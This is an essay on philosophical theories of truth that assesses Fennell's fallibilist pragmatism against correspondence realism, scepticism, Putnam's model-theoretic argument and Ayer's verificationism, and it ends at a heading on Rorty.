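# Fallibilist pragmatism about truth, between correspondence realism and relativism

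## Truth and justification: the question and three answers

Philosophical theories of truth are attempts to explain what it is for a belief to be true. Much of the dispute over them is about how a belief's truth relates to whether there is good evidence for it. For example, people once believed that the earth was flat, and what they could see around them seemed to support this. They changed their minds when later evidence favoured a roughly spherical earth, although the earth's shape had stayed the same.

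The case involves two properties of a belief, justification and truth. Justification is the reasons or evidence that support a belief for someone at a time. The flat-earth belief had some justification for a person who had only ever looked at the horizon, but it has none for a person who has seen satellite pictures. Truth does not change with the evidence in this way. For the belief to have been true while people were justified in it and false afterwards, the earth would have had to change from flat to round. In *Pragmatism and Post-Truth* (2024), John Fennell takes this example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam and draws the same conclusion. An ancient who guessed without evidence that the earth was round would have had a true belief with no justification. Hardly anyone disputes the distinction. Littlejohn, in *Justification and the Truth-Connection*, quotes the epistemologist William Alston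 as saying that justification is "by common consent" distinct from truth, since false beliefs can be justified.

Philosophers disagree about how to reconcile two intuitions about truth and justification. The first is that truth does not depend on what we are justified in believing, and no amount of justification makes a belief true. The second is that better justification should make truth more likely. Otherwise it would be hard to see why anyone who wanted the truth would collect evidence.

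Worded this way, the intuitions are compatible. A thermometer's reading is different from the temperature of the room, but a good thermometer's reading is probably close to it. The difficulty is explaining why justification should be any guide to truth if truth is wholly independent of it. Fennell also ties a much stronger idea to the second intuition, that a claim nobody could ever check is a "metaphysical fairytale" and so not even a candidate for truth. One can accept that evidence is a guide to truth without accepting this stronger idea.

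### Theories of truth

On the correspondence theory, a belief is true when the world is as the belief represents it. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who wrote that to say of what is that it is, is true. Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore gave it its best-known modern form around 1910, on which a belief is true when there is a fact that corresponds to it and false when there is no such fact. Facts, on this view, are things in their own right, with objects and properties as their parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) gives the example of the belief that a man called Ramey sings. If he sings, the world contains a fact consisting of Ramey and singing, and the belief matches it part for part. Negative beliefs are more awkward, since it is unclear whether there is also a fact of Ramey's not dancing. Some later correspondence theorists do without facts and start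 from what words refer to or apply to. "The earth" refers to the earth, "is round" applies to round things, and the sentence "The earth is round" is true if the earth is one of those things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* notes that the label is also used broadly, for any view on which truth consists in a relation to reality. Such views usually go with realism, the belief that there is a world independent of how we think about it and that our thoughts are about that world. Putnam's term "metaphysical realism" refers to the more specific view that even an ideally justified theory of the world could be false.

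An epistemic theory of truth defines truth by justification, verification or acceptance, actual or ideal. Verificationism is the plainest example. Logical positivists such as A. J. Ayer held that a statement has meaning only if some possible experience would verify or falsify it. This leads easily to the view that a true statement is one that possible experience verifies, which allows for truths that nobody has yet checked but not for truths that nobody could check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the claim that there is uranium in some region of the universe too distant for anyone to inspect before the universe ends. A realist takes this claim to be true or false regardless, while a verificationist has no reason to call it either. Other epistemic theories replace verification with another notion. On the coherence theory, a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent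 system of beliefs. Putnam in 1981 explained truth as what would be justified under ideal conditions, a proposal close to Peirce's remarks about the end of inquiry.

Deflationism is the view that calling a claim true adds little or nothing to asserting it, so truth has no deep nature to analyse. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that "it is true that the earth is round" means the same as "the earth is round". Everyone in the debate can accept a weaker version of this, namely that "the earth is round" is true if and only if the earth is round. Deflationists add that such equivalences are all there is to say about truth. They still think the word is useful, because it lets speakers generalise. Without it, someone who wanted to say that everything the Pope says is true would have to repeat every statement he ever makes. According to the entry on deflationism in the Stanford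 Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), the deflationist objection to correspondence, coherence and ideal-inquiry theorists is that they all assume truth has a nature. Deflationists can still distinguish truth from justification. The sentence "people were justified in believing that the earth was flat, but it wasn't" marks the difference without using the word "true".

### Relativism, radical scepticism and fallibilism

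There are also some general positions on how truth relates to justification, and the argument over pragmatism is largely about which of these theories of truth leads to which position.

Relativism about truth is the view that what is true varies with what a person or community is justified in believing. A relativist speaks of what is true for us and what is true for them, and denies that there is a further question about who is right. At the other extreme, radical scepticism is the view that justification gives no reason to think a belief true, so a belief with excellent evidence is no more likely to be true than one with none. This is stronger than the claim that good evidence sometimes misleads. The usual illustration is Descartes's all-powerful deceiver, who could be feeding us every experience we have.

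Fallibilism is the view that any belief, however well justified, could turn out false. The word comes from Peirce, and almost all epistemologists now accept the thesis in some form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* defines it more carefully as the thesis that all beliefs are "only, at best, fallibly justified", meaning that even scrupulously gathered and weighed evidence leaves some room for rational doubt. This does not imply that all our beliefs are false or that we know nothing, and most fallibilists think we know a great deal. Fallibilism concerns how good our reasons are for believing, for example, that there are kangaroos in Australia, not whether there might have been none. The thesis needs a small adjustment for mathematics, because the belief that two and two make four could not be false. A fallibilist says instead that the ways people arrive at such beliefs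 (memory, teachers, attempted proofs) can also produce false ones.

The three positions differ on how to judge an ancient who believed that the earth was flat. A relativist says that his belief was true for him. A radical sceptic says that his evidence gave him no reason to think it true, and that ours gives us no reason to think the earth round. A fallibilist says that he had decent reasons but was wrong, and that we have much better reasons, though we could still be wrong about something ourselves.

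The fallibilist's verdict is the sensible one, but it concerns beliefs and their justification and is not yet a theory of truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fallibilism as "not a thesis about truths in themselves". Saying that a belief could turn out false uses the notion of falsity without explaining it, so philosophers who explain it very differently can say this. A correspondence theorist can be a fallibilist, meaning that the world may not be as our best evidence suggests, and so can a deflationist. Only the relativist who equates being true with being justified now plainly cannot, since on that view no belief could be both justified now and false. Fallibilist pragmatists therefore need to add something to fallibilism to have their own position on truth. They draw this addition from a method for making concepts clear.

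### Peirce, James and the pragmatic maxim

Pragmatism began in the United States around 1870, in the discussions of the Metaphysical Club at Harvard. The two members most important for this report are Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), a logician, working scientist and philosopher, and his friend William James (1842–1910), a psychologist and philosopher whose lectures made the movement famous.

Peirce stated the pragmatic maxim in 1878, in "How to Make Our Ideas Clear". He proposed that we clarify a concept by considering what effects with practical bearings we take its object to have; our conception of those effects is our whole conception of the object. His first example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008) retells, is hardness. To call a thing hard is to say that many other substances will not scratch it, which is useful to know if you want to break a window.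 The effects include those that would occur if someone ran the test, so a stone that nobody ever tries to scratch can still be hard. Peirce thought of the maxim as a third step in understanding a concept, after being able to pick out instances of it and being able to define it verbally. A verbal definition only replaces some words with others, and a person who can give one may still not know what to do with those words.

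James took up the method in lectures of 1898 and in his book *Pragmatism* (1907), chiefly as a way to end disputes. In his best-known illustration, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and the dispute is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing from north of the squirrel to east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Once people have chosen a meaning, they have nothing left to argue about. Volpe (2015), in *Truth and Justification*, sets Peirce's maxim beside James's short version: "there can be no difference anywhere that doesn't make a difference elsewhere".

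Applied to truth, this raises the question of what practical difference it makes to call a belief true rather than clever or well justified. Peirce's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) reconstructs it, is that a true belief will withstand future inquiry, so one can depend on it. He thought the correspondence theory was correct as far as it went, but merely a "nominal" definition that was no help to anyone trying to find things out. He offered instead a pragmatic elucidation, which explains a concept by its role in practice. James emphasized how beliefs guide us through experience and pass the tests we set them, and he described this testing as a process in which an idea "becomes true".

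The maxim can be used to reject distinctions that a fallibilist wants to keep. The American philosopher Richard Rorty (1931–2007) used it against the distinction between truth and justification. If I doubt one of my beliefs, he argued, all I can do is look for reasons for and against it. Asking whether it is true is therefore the same activity as asking whether it is justified, and the distinction does not affect what I should believe now. Volpe replies that even if Rorty is right about the activity, the distinction has a practical use, because truth explains why people succeed in what they do and justification cannot. If two travellers have equally good evidence for different routes to the same town and only one arrives, their justification does not explain why. This seems right, and it shows that a pragmatist can keep the distinction on pragmatist grounds. But it leaves open what truth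 is, and a correspondence theorist will say that the traveller arrived because the road went where he thought it did.

### What Fennell sets out to show

Fennell aims to describe an account of truth that respects both intuitions and leads neither to relativism nor to radical scepticism. He assembles it from parts of James and Peirce and does not insist that either of them held the whole of it. The argument runs in this order:

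1. Correspondence theorists respect the first intuition, since on their account no degree of justification ever amounts to truth.
2. By separating truth from justification so completely, they open the way to radical scepticism. It is a short step from thinking that the two are different in kind to thinking that they have nothing to do with each other.
3. Verificationists close the gap by defining truth in terms of justification, and so respect the second intuition.
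4. In doing this they risk equating what is true with what people are justified in believing at a given time. That is relativism, and the flat earth is the counterexample.
5. Ideal justification, meaning justification under perfect conditions or at the end of inquiry, offers no escape. If such conditions are beyond our reach, the sceptical problem returns, and if they are within it, relativism does.
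6. James provides a better model. "Becoming true" means being taken to be true, which is a process that can always change direction. Being true is a matter of continuing, in the long run, to agree with experience and with our other beliefs while disturbing the well-established ones as little as possible.
7. Peirce provides a safeguard against scepticism. Only real doubt, prompted by a specific reason, counts against a settled belief, and the bare possibility of error does not.
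8. Truth therefore never equals what is justified at a given time, although it remains tied to justification. We check our present beliefs against later beliefs that meet the same tests, and need no comparison with a world beyond all inquiry.
9. The account also proves itself in practice. Fennell applies it to academic freedom on American campuses, where he argues that it keeps every view open to challenge without obliging anyone to give a discredited view another hearing until someone produces a new reason for it.

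## Does the correspondence theory lead to radical scepticism?

Fennell objects that the correspondence theory opens the way to radical scepticism. If he is right, this is a problem for many philosophers, very few of whom think that evidence is worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on correspondence cites a 2009 survey of staff at 99 leading philosophy departments, in which about 51% accepted or leaned towards a correspondence theory, 25% towards deflationism and only 7% towards an epistemic theory.

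In its simplest form the argument has three steps:

1. A belief is true when the world is as the belief represents it, and how the world is does not depend on anyone's justification.
2. So even the best justification does not guarantee that a belief is true.
3. So justification gives no reason to think that any belief is true.

Step 2 follows from step 1, at least for beliefs about things like tables and planets, but step 3 does not follow from step 2. A positive result on a medical test is different from having the infection, and does not guarantee it. But if nine in ten people who test positive are infected, a positive result is a good reason to think that you are. To reach step 3, a sceptic would have to show that justification does not make truth more likely, and the first two steps have nothing to do with likelihood.

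Fennell claims only that separating truth from justification "opens the door" to radical scepticism, not that it strictly entails it. But his way of distinguishing the radical sceptic from the fallibilist makes scepticism seem to follow more easily than it does. He says the radical sceptic thinks truth and justification are separate "in principle", while the fallibilist thinks that justified beliefs are sometimes in fact false. Infections and test results are also separate in principle, since we can explain what an infection is without mentioning tests, but the tests are still usually right. A correspondence theorist separates truth from justification in this harmless sense, and needs a further reason to think that the two are unrelated.

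### Descartes's deceiver

Fennell illustrates this with Descartes's all-powerful deceiver. Suppose a woman sees a table, close up and in good light. The deceiver could be giving her exactly this experience with no table there. Looking again would not help, since he would supply that experience too. Descartes thought this could be so even though no experience could confirm or refute it. Fennell reasonably infers that Descartes had a realist conception of truth, because a verificationist would dismiss the hypothesis as meaningless. He then concludes that, on Descartes's conception, the woman's experience gives her no good reason to think there is a table.

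That conclusion repeats the jump from step 2 to step 3. An example with invented numbers shows the mistake. Suppose she considers three possibilities before she enters the room, and she updates her confidence in each by the ordinary rules of probability.

| Possibility | Probability before looking | Chance of seeming to see a table | Probability after seeming to see one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table, no deceiver | 50% | 99% | 98.8% |
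| No table, no deceiver | 49.9% | 1% | 1.0% |
| No table, and a deceiver who fakes one | 0.1% | 100% | 0.2% |

Her experience raises her confidence that there is a table from even odds to near certainty, so it is an excellent reason to believe there is one. But it is not evidence against the deceiver. His probability has doubled, and the odds of a real table against a faked one have fallen from 500 to 1 to 495 to 1.

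The sceptic's best response is to ask why she gave the deceiver such a low probability to begin with. If she had thought the deceiver as likely as the table, her experience would have left them about equally likely. This is a serious question, and she cannot answer it with more experience, since a deceiver could have produced all her past experience too. But it concerns how plausible the hypotheses are before the evidence comes in, and it arises whatever she thinks truth is. A deflationist can raise it without using the word "true", by saying that everything could look just like this even if there were no table.

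The sceptic's argument therefore requires a world that is independent of our experience. Belief in such a world often accompanies the correspondence theory, but the two are distinct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, deflationists typically believe in an independent world while rejecting correspondence, and a few correspondence theorists, such as the idealist J. M. E. McTaggart, have held that reality is mental. The deflationists face Descartes's problem in full, while a correspondence theorist who thought that tables were made of experiences would have much less of a problem. Fennell uses "realism" for both the theory of truth and the belief in an independent world, which makes the difficulty seem to come from the theory of truth when it comes from the other belief.

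### Comparing beliefs with the facts

Michael Williams, an epistemologist who has written extensively on scepticism, states a stronger version of the argument in his book *Unnatural Doubts*, and Fennell quotes it in a note. It concerns whether we could ever show that justification leads to truth. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. If we do not define truth in terms of justification, there is no conceptual connection between the two.
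2. Any connection must therefore be empirical, like the connection between a test result and an infection.
3. To establish an empirical connection, we would have to take the beliefs that we count as justified and see how many of them are true.
4. To see that, we would need a way of grasping the facts that did not depend on the beliefs we already find credible.
5. We have no such way.
6. So we cannot show that what we call justification makes truth likely.

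Researchers validate a new medical test by comparing its results with another way of finding out who is infected, such as growing the organism in a laboratory. Anyone who doubts the laboratory method can compare it with something else. But if someone doubts all our ways of finding things out, there is nothing left to compare them with.

Premise 4 is close to an old objection to the correspondence theory, which goes back to Berkeley and Kant. According to this objection, we cannot step outside our own minds and compare a belief directly with reality, because we encounter reality only through perception and thought. If truth is a match with reality, it would follow that nobody can know that any belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this objection may have turned more people against the correspondence theory than any other.

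The argument that the correspondence theory leads to radical scepticism depends on a doubtful assumption, that to know a belief is true one must detect whatever truth consists in. By that standard, nobody knew that the Nile contained water until chemists discovered that water is H2O. But people did know, because they could see and taste it. Similarly, a belief's truth may consist in its matching the facts even though nobody finds out that it is true by checking for a match. Someone who wants to know whether it is raining looks out of the window; she does not compare her belief with the rain. On the usual definitions of knowledge, she knows that it is raining only if her belief is true and she is justified in holding it, but she does not first have to know that the belief is true.

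The rivals of the correspondence theory do no better by this standard. A coherence theorist, for example, cannot survey her whole system of beliefs to find out whether a new belief fits.

These replies answer the old objection but leave most of Williams's argument unanswered. The woman at the window can know that it is raining and still have no answer for someone who asks why looking is any guide to the weather. She can say that looking has worked in the past, but she knows this from looking and from remembering what she saw.

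### Putnam's attack on metaphysical realism

Hilary Putnam went further and argued that the possibility the sceptic relies on makes no sense. In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) describes metaphysical realism as the view that each of our words refers to a definite piece, or kind of piece, of the world, and that the world is as it is however we represent it. On this view, truth is "radically non-epistemic", and even an ideal theory could be false, since we might all be brains in a vat.

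His main argument uses a result from logic. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, together with an assignment of the theory's words to those objects, on which every sentence of the theory comes out true. In 1930 Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent theory of a certain standard form has a model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* explains, and logicians can show further that a theory with an infinite model has models of every infinite size. Putnam then reasons as follows:

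1. Take an ideal theory, one that is complete and consistent, gets every observation right as far as anyone can tell, and meets any other standard we care to set. Leave open whether it is true.
2. Assume that the world contains infinitely many things and that this is also a claim of the theory.
3. The theory is consistent, so it has a model with exactly as many objects as the world.
4. Pair off the objects in the model with the things in the world, one to one.
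5. Wherever a word applied to an object in the model, let it apply to the paired thing in the world.
6. On this way of matching words to things, every sentence of the theory is true of the world.

A realist will object that our words do not refer to these things. Putnam asks what could make that so. The new matching agrees with all the observations, because the theory does, and it meets every theoretical standard, because it makes the whole theory true. He concludes that we have no way to single out some other matching as the intended one, and that it makes no sense to suppose an ideal theory could be false.

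To illustrate the manoeuvre, suppose that only the Sun, the Earth and the Moon exist, and that "orbits" applies to a pair only when the first goes directly round the second. The Earth then orbits the Sun, and the Moon orbits the Earth, so a theory that the Sun and the Moon both orbit the Earth is false. But if we let "orbits" apply to the Sun paired with the Earth, and to the Moon paired with the Earth, the same theory comes out true. We have evidence against this theory, whereas Putnam's argument concerns a theory with no evidence against it, where a realist would still want to say that it could be false.

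We can also change what the words refer to without changing which sentences are true and which are false. In the same small world, we could shift the reference of every word from the Earth to the Moon, from the Moon to the Sun, and from the Sun to the Earth.

| Words | Ordinary reference | New reference |
|---|---|---|
| "the Earth" | the Earth | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | the Sun |
| "the Sun" | the Sun | the Earth |
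| "is a star" | the Sun | the Earth |
| "orbits" | Earth and Sun; Moon and Earth | Moon and Earth; Sun and Moon |

"The Sun is a star" is now about the Earth, and "is a star" now applies to the Earth, so the sentence is still true. "The Earth orbits the Sun" is now about the Moon and the Earth, in that order, which is one of the new pairs for "orbits", so it is still true. "The Sun orbits the Earth" is now about the Earth and the Moon, in that order, which is not one of the pairs, so it is still false. "Everything orbits something" used to be false because of the Sun and is now false because of the Earth. Every sentence in this vocabulary keeps its truth value, because names and predicates have all been shifted by the same step. A predicate applies to what a name refers to exactly when it did before, and sentences built with words like "not", "and", "some" and "all" keep their truth values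 too.

Putnam later extended the idea to possible situations. In an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), he reinterprets "cat" and "mat" so that in the actual world they apply to cherries and trees respectively, yet "A cat is on a mat" keeps its ordinary truth value in every possible world. So even a complete list of which sentences would be true in which circumstances would not settle what "cat" refers to. These permutations preserve falsehoods as well as truths, so they do not show that an ideal theory must be true. Putnam needs the first argument for that conclusion.

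The obvious reply is that "the Earth" refers to the Earth, and not the Moon, because the Earth is what people were standing on and looking at when they learned and passed on the word. Putnam anticipated this and answered that how "causes" comes to refer to causation is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" comes to refer to cats. If a realist adds the sentence "Our words refer to the things that cause us to use them" to her theory, Putnam can reinterpret "refer" and "cause" along with all her other words so that this sentence is also true. He later called such additions "just more theory".

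In 1984 the philosopher David Lewis replied that Putnam had confused meeting a condition with making a statement of the condition true. Suppose a club admits only people over eighteen. If a ten-year-old uses "eighteen" to mean eight, his sentence "I am over eighteen" is true, but he still does not qualify. Similarly, the realist requires "the Earth" to refer to whatever actually causes our use of it. An interpretation on which "the Earth" refers to the Moon does not meet this condition, whatever "cause" refers to on that interpretation. Lewis also thought that causes might not settle reference completely. He suggested that, other things being equal, words refer to groups whose members are really similar, as cats are and the members of most arbitrary collections are not.

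Michael Resnik supported Lewis's distinction in 1987. If a theory includes the claim that its words meet some condition, any interpretation that makes the whole theory true also makes this claim true, even if the interpretation does not meet the condition. So the truth of the claim on an interpretation is no evidence that the interpretation meets the condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers seem to think Lewis and Resnik are right, although Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button have since defended more careful versions of Putnam's argument. Whether these succeed is an open question. Lewis's reply does seem sufficient against Putnam's original argument. Putnam set out to show that metaphysical realism is incoherent, so he has to argue from premises a metaphysical realist would accept, and she accepts that some things cause others regardless of what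 anyone means by "cause".

Putnam gave a second argument in the same paper. One geometer describes a line as made up of points. Another thinks there are only line segments, and uses "point" as shorthand for a set of shorter and shorter segments. Each can translate what the other says, and Putnam saw no fact about the line that would make one of them right and the other wrong. Physics has many such pairs of descriptions. If every feature of the world depends on a choice of description like this, we can say nothing about how the world is in itself.

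A realist can concede some of this. Alston (2001), in *A sensible metaphysical realism*, allows that the existence of some things, such as the sum of two unrelated objects, depends on how we choose to organise our descriptions, while insisting that natural kinds and the basic structures of physics do not. Realists also never had to believe in a single complete description of the world, as Sankey argues in *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect*. Michael Devitt's realism, for example, is just the view that most of the things recognised by common sense and science, such as stones, cats and electrons, exist whether or not anyone thinks about them.

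The outcome of this debate matters less for radical scepticism than one might expect. If Putnam is right, an ideal theory could not be false, so the sceptic's hypothesis is no more intelligible than the realist's picture. Putnam drew this conclusion himself, and according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Putnam, Hilary (1926–2016)* (2017), he thought the metaphysical realist and the sceptic both assume a vantage point outside every language. If Putnam is wrong, an ideal theory could be false. This is only step 2 of the simple argument, applied to the best justification imaginable, and it still does not follow that such a theory is unlikely to be true.

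One of Putnam's other arguments may help correspondence theorists. In 1981 he argued that a brain which had always been in a vat could not even think that it was in one. Words get their reference partly from causal contact with things, and such a brain has had no contact with vats, so its word "vat" would refer at most to something in the images that the computer feeds it. The brain's sentence "I am a brain in a vat" would then be false. A correspondence theorist can accept this account of reference and add that most of the brain's ordinary beliefs correspond well enough to what they are really about. The help is limited, because the argument does not apply to someone whose brain was put in a vat last night and who learned the word "vat" in the normal way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions Putnam's claim to have shown that we could not possibly be brains in vats. A brain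 could be in a vat even if it could not think that it was.

### Reliabilism and fallibilist realism

Williams's argument about checking needs a different answer, and the best available one is reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman gave the standard version in 1979. Looking at nearby objects in good light is a reliable process for creatures like us, and wishful thinking is not. The believer does not have to prove that the process is reliable, or even think about it. A process can be reliable without such proof, just as a medical test can be accurate before anyone has validated it.

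Reliabilists can reject premise 1 of Williams's argument. They define justification in terms of truth, which connects the two just as defining truth in terms of justification would, and they can still hold that truth consists in correspondence. Similarly, the meaning of "widow" involves marriage, but we can explain what marriage is without the idea of a widow. It can therefore follow from the meaning of "justified" that justified beliefs tend to be true, even if the meaning of "true" involves nothing epistemic.

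They can also accept the conclusion in step 6 without becoming radical sceptics. If Williams's argument works, it establishes only that we cannot show that justification makes truth likely, and justification may still make truth likely. A patient who takes an accurate but unvalidated test gets a result that indicates whether she is infected, even though nobody can yet tell her that it does.

Many people find this unsatisfying because it leaves open whether looking is reliable. Psychologists study which illusions people are prone to, and Sankey points out that biologists study how well other animals' perceptions fit their surroundings. We can thus examine the relation between a perceiver and the world from our own human standpoint, without what Putnam called a God's Eye view. Such studies sometimes find that a process is unreliable. But the researchers rely on their own eyes to conduct them.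 Alston argued that every serious attempt to show that sense perception is reliable is circular in this way. He thought that such an argument can still justify someone in believing that perception is reliable, provided that it is. However, a crystal-ball gazer could also consult her ball about whether crystal balls are reliable. Her argument is worthless because they are unreliable, but this doesn't help anyone who is trying to find out which of the two methods to trust.

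Victims of the deceiver pose another problem. A woman he has fooled all her life has the same experiences as we do and reasons from them just as well. On Goldman's definition her beliefs about tables are unjustified, because her way of forming them nearly always leads to error. This seems harsh, since she has as much evidence for them as anybody. A correspondence theorist should probably admit that her beliefs are as well supported as ours, and claim only that such evidence makes truth likely in a world like ours. The connection between justification and truth then depends on our circumstances, which the victim does not share. Fennell wants the two to be conceptually related, but his second intuition was only that better justification makes a belief more likely to be true, and a dependable connection is enough for that.

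Fallibilist realism combines the correspondence theory with the admission that we may always be wrong. The philosopher of science Karl Popper compared truth to a mountain peak that is nearly always in cloud. A climber may be unable to tell the summit from a lesser peak, but the summit exists regardless, and he can often tell that he has not reached it, for example when he comes to an overhanging wall. Popper found the idea of correspondence useful because it makes sense of the thought that a theory we now accept is mistaken, and therefore of looking for its mistakes.

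Popper's view fits the second intuition less well, however, because he denied that evidence ever makes a theory probable. He thought we should prefer a theory that has survived severe tests, but that its survival does not make it likely to be true. For scientific theories, this comes close to step 3. But Popper based his conclusion on his rejection of induction, not on the correspondence theory, and other fallibilist realists do not share it. Alston, for example, was a realist about truth who held that a good ground for a belief makes the belief likely to be true. One can consistently hold both views and add that any such ground could sometimes mislead. This position respects both of Fennell's intuitions without any pragmatism.

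### Williams's diagnosis

Williams traces scepticism ultimately to an assumption about knowledge, which he calls epistemological realism, rather than to realism about truth. According to this assumption, our beliefs fall into natural kinds with a fixed order of priority. Beliefs about our own experience come first, and beliefs about the world around us must rest on them, whatever the subject and whoever is asking. Anyone who accepts this has to justify all her beliefs about the world at once, from experience alone, and she will fail. Williams rejects the assumption and holds that what needs justifying and what can serve as evidence depend on the inquiry. A historian who asks whether a letter is genuine takes it for granted that there was a past in which someone could have written it, and this does not undermine her conclusions.

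This diagnosis is controversial. Janvid (2006), in *Contextualism in Doubt*, thinks that the priority of experience over other beliefs does not explain how traditional epistemology became exposed to scepticism. He points instead to two ideas: that claims to knowledge must always appeal to sensory experience, and that the evidence does not decide between rival hypotheses. The odds of 500 to 1 that became 495 to 1 illustrate the second idea. Neither diagnosis mentions what truth consists in, and someone who gave up the correspondence theory but kept the assumptions about knowledge would still be open to the sceptic's arguments.

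So the second step of Fennell's argument is much weaker than he needs. Correspondence theorists are not committed to radical scepticism, and they can avoid it without giving up fallibilism. They are at a disadvantage in one respect, because their account of truth leaves open the possibility that all our best-justified beliefs are false, which a verificationist can rule out by definition. They therefore have to explain separately why justification is a guide to truth, and the existing explanations will not persuade anyone who doubts all our methods at once.

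## Does defining truth by justification lead to relativism?

Fennell thinks that verificationists, who define truth by justification, risk making truth relative. Whether they do depends on what they mean by verification. A. J. Ayer, Fennell's main example, held a different view of truth from the one Fennell draws from his work.

### From a test of meaning to a theory of truth

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer proposed the test that a sentence states a fact, for a given person, only if she knows what observations would lead her to accept or reject it. "There are mountains on the far side of the Moon" passed because people knew what they would look for there, although no rocket could yet take them. The philosopher F. H. Bradley had written that the Absolute (roughly, reality as a single whole) enters into evolution and progress but is itself incapable of them. This failed because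 Ayer could not conceive of any observation that would bear on it. He exempted logic and mathematics, whose statements he thought were true by definition.

Ayer counted a factual claim as meaningful if some possible observation would be relevant to it. He did not require conclusive proof, because he did not want to call general laws and claims about the past meaningless. No number of poisonings proves that arsenic always poisons, and no document proves beyond all doubt what happened centuries ago. He was a thorough fallibilist, and held that every factual statement is a hypothesis that later experience could discredit.

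Ayer applied the test to the claim that the whole world of sense-experience is unreal. We discover sensory errors through further sense-experience, as when a stick that looks bent in water feels straight. No further experience could show that all experience was misleading, so he called the claim nonsensical. Fennell extends this reasoning to Descartes's deceiver. If everything would look the same with or without the deceiver, no observation counts for or against him. A positivist therefore holds that a sentence about him is neither true nor false, and that there is no sceptical problem to answer.

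This dismissal is less secure than it looks. "A deceiver is making this woman seem to see a table" implies that she will seem to see a table, which is a consequence for experience, so the sentence passes Ayer's lenient test. A verificationist can reply that "There is a table" has the same consequence. But if the two sentences share all their consequences, the natural conclusion is that they mean the same thing, not that one of them is meaningless. Even that conclusion needs a stronger principle, that a statement's meaning is the way we would verify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* reports that Ayer later admitted he had been vague about which principle he intended. Under the stronger principle, if the deceiver gave the woman every experience that a table could give her, she would be right to think there was a table.

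Ayer also failed to find an exact wording for the lenient test. At first he counted a statement as meaningful if, together with other premises, it implied an observation that those premises did not imply alone. But any nonsense passes this test, because we can add the premise "If that is so, the kettle is hot" and deduce that the kettle is hot. Ayer tightened the wording for the second edition, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that this did not help. Let S be any metaphysical statement, and take the compound "Either the lamp is off and the kettle is hot, or the window is open and S is false." If we add that the lamp is on, it follows that the window is open, so the compound is testable. If we add S to the compound instead, it follows that the kettle is hot, so S is testable too. Ayer still believed that meaning and evidence are closely connected, but a verificationist needs more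 than that belief to reject the deceiver hypothesis as meaningless.

Fennell treats a theory of truth as a "straightforward corollary" of the test for meaning. If a statement is meaningful when possible experience could verify or falsify it, then it is true when possible experience verifies it, that is, when the experiences it predicts would occur. But if every meaningful statement is testable, it follows only that every truth is testable, not that being true consists in passing a test. Similarly, even if litmus paper detected every acid, being an acid would not consist in turning litmus paper red.

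Ayer was a deflationist about truth and did not define it by verification, though he thought philosophers could usefully describe how we test statements. On his view, we test factual statements by whether they help us predict experience, and passing the test makes a hypothesis more probable but never certain. Ayer also denied that believing something makes it true. He could therefore consistently say that people once had evidence that the earth was flat, even though it was round all along.

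### The argument from the shape of the earth

The charge of relativism is a better fit for someone who does define truth by justification. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a belief is true exactly when the people who hold it are justified in holding it.
2. Ancient people were justified in believing that the earth was flat, and we are not.
3. So "The earth is flat" was true then and is false now.
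4. "The earth is flat" is true exactly when the earth is flat.
5. So the earth was flat then and is not flat now.
6. The earth did not change shape in this way, so the definition in step 1 is wrong.

Fennell does not state step 4, but the argument needs it. A relativist can reply that the sentence was only "true for them", which does not imply that the earth was ever flat. She then has to reject step 4, which correspondence theorists and deflationists both accept. It also becomes unclear why "true for them" means more than "justified for them".

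The argument refutes the definition in step 1. Fennell directs it at epistemic theories in general, although he has just explained that verificationists make truth depend on what we could possibly find out, regardless of what we can find out at a given time. On that view, "The earth is flat" was false in antiquity too, because anyone who had gone into space would have seen that it is round.

A verificationist has to use "verifiable" to mean that all the relevant observations, taken together, would support the claim. If one favourable experience were enough, the theory would contradict itself, because the view across a plain would make it true that the earth is flat and the view from orbit would make it true that it is round. The table compares this definition with some others.

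| A belief is true if ... | Was the ancients' belief in a flat earth true? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| the people who hold it are justified at the time | Yes | Truth varies with the evidence |
| we are justified in it now | No | None of our own justified beliefs could be false |
| someone, at some time, has had good evidence for it | Yes, and so is our belief in a round one | Contradictory beliefs are both true |
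| all the relevant observations would together support it | No | It needs a fixed standard for weighing observations |

Defining truth as what we are now justified in believing does not imply that the earth changed shape, since we are now justified in thinking that it was always round. The definition is faulty because it makes us infallible whenever we are justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classical pragmatist John Dewey held instead that claims are neither true nor false until inquiry has tested them. This makes truth depend on when people investigate, though it does not make truth differ from one community to another. Given step 4, it also has the odd result that "The earth is round" was not true, and so the earth was not round, until somebody tested the claim.

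Only the last definition in the table both implies that the ancients were wrong and allows that we could be wrong too. But it can still lead to relativism, because what a body of observations supports depends on how people weigh it. If communities weigh evidence differently, and each community's own standard decides what is true for it, truth will vary even between communities that have made the same observations. A verificationist avoids relativism only if the standard in the definition is the same for everyone.

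### Rorty on the uses of "true"

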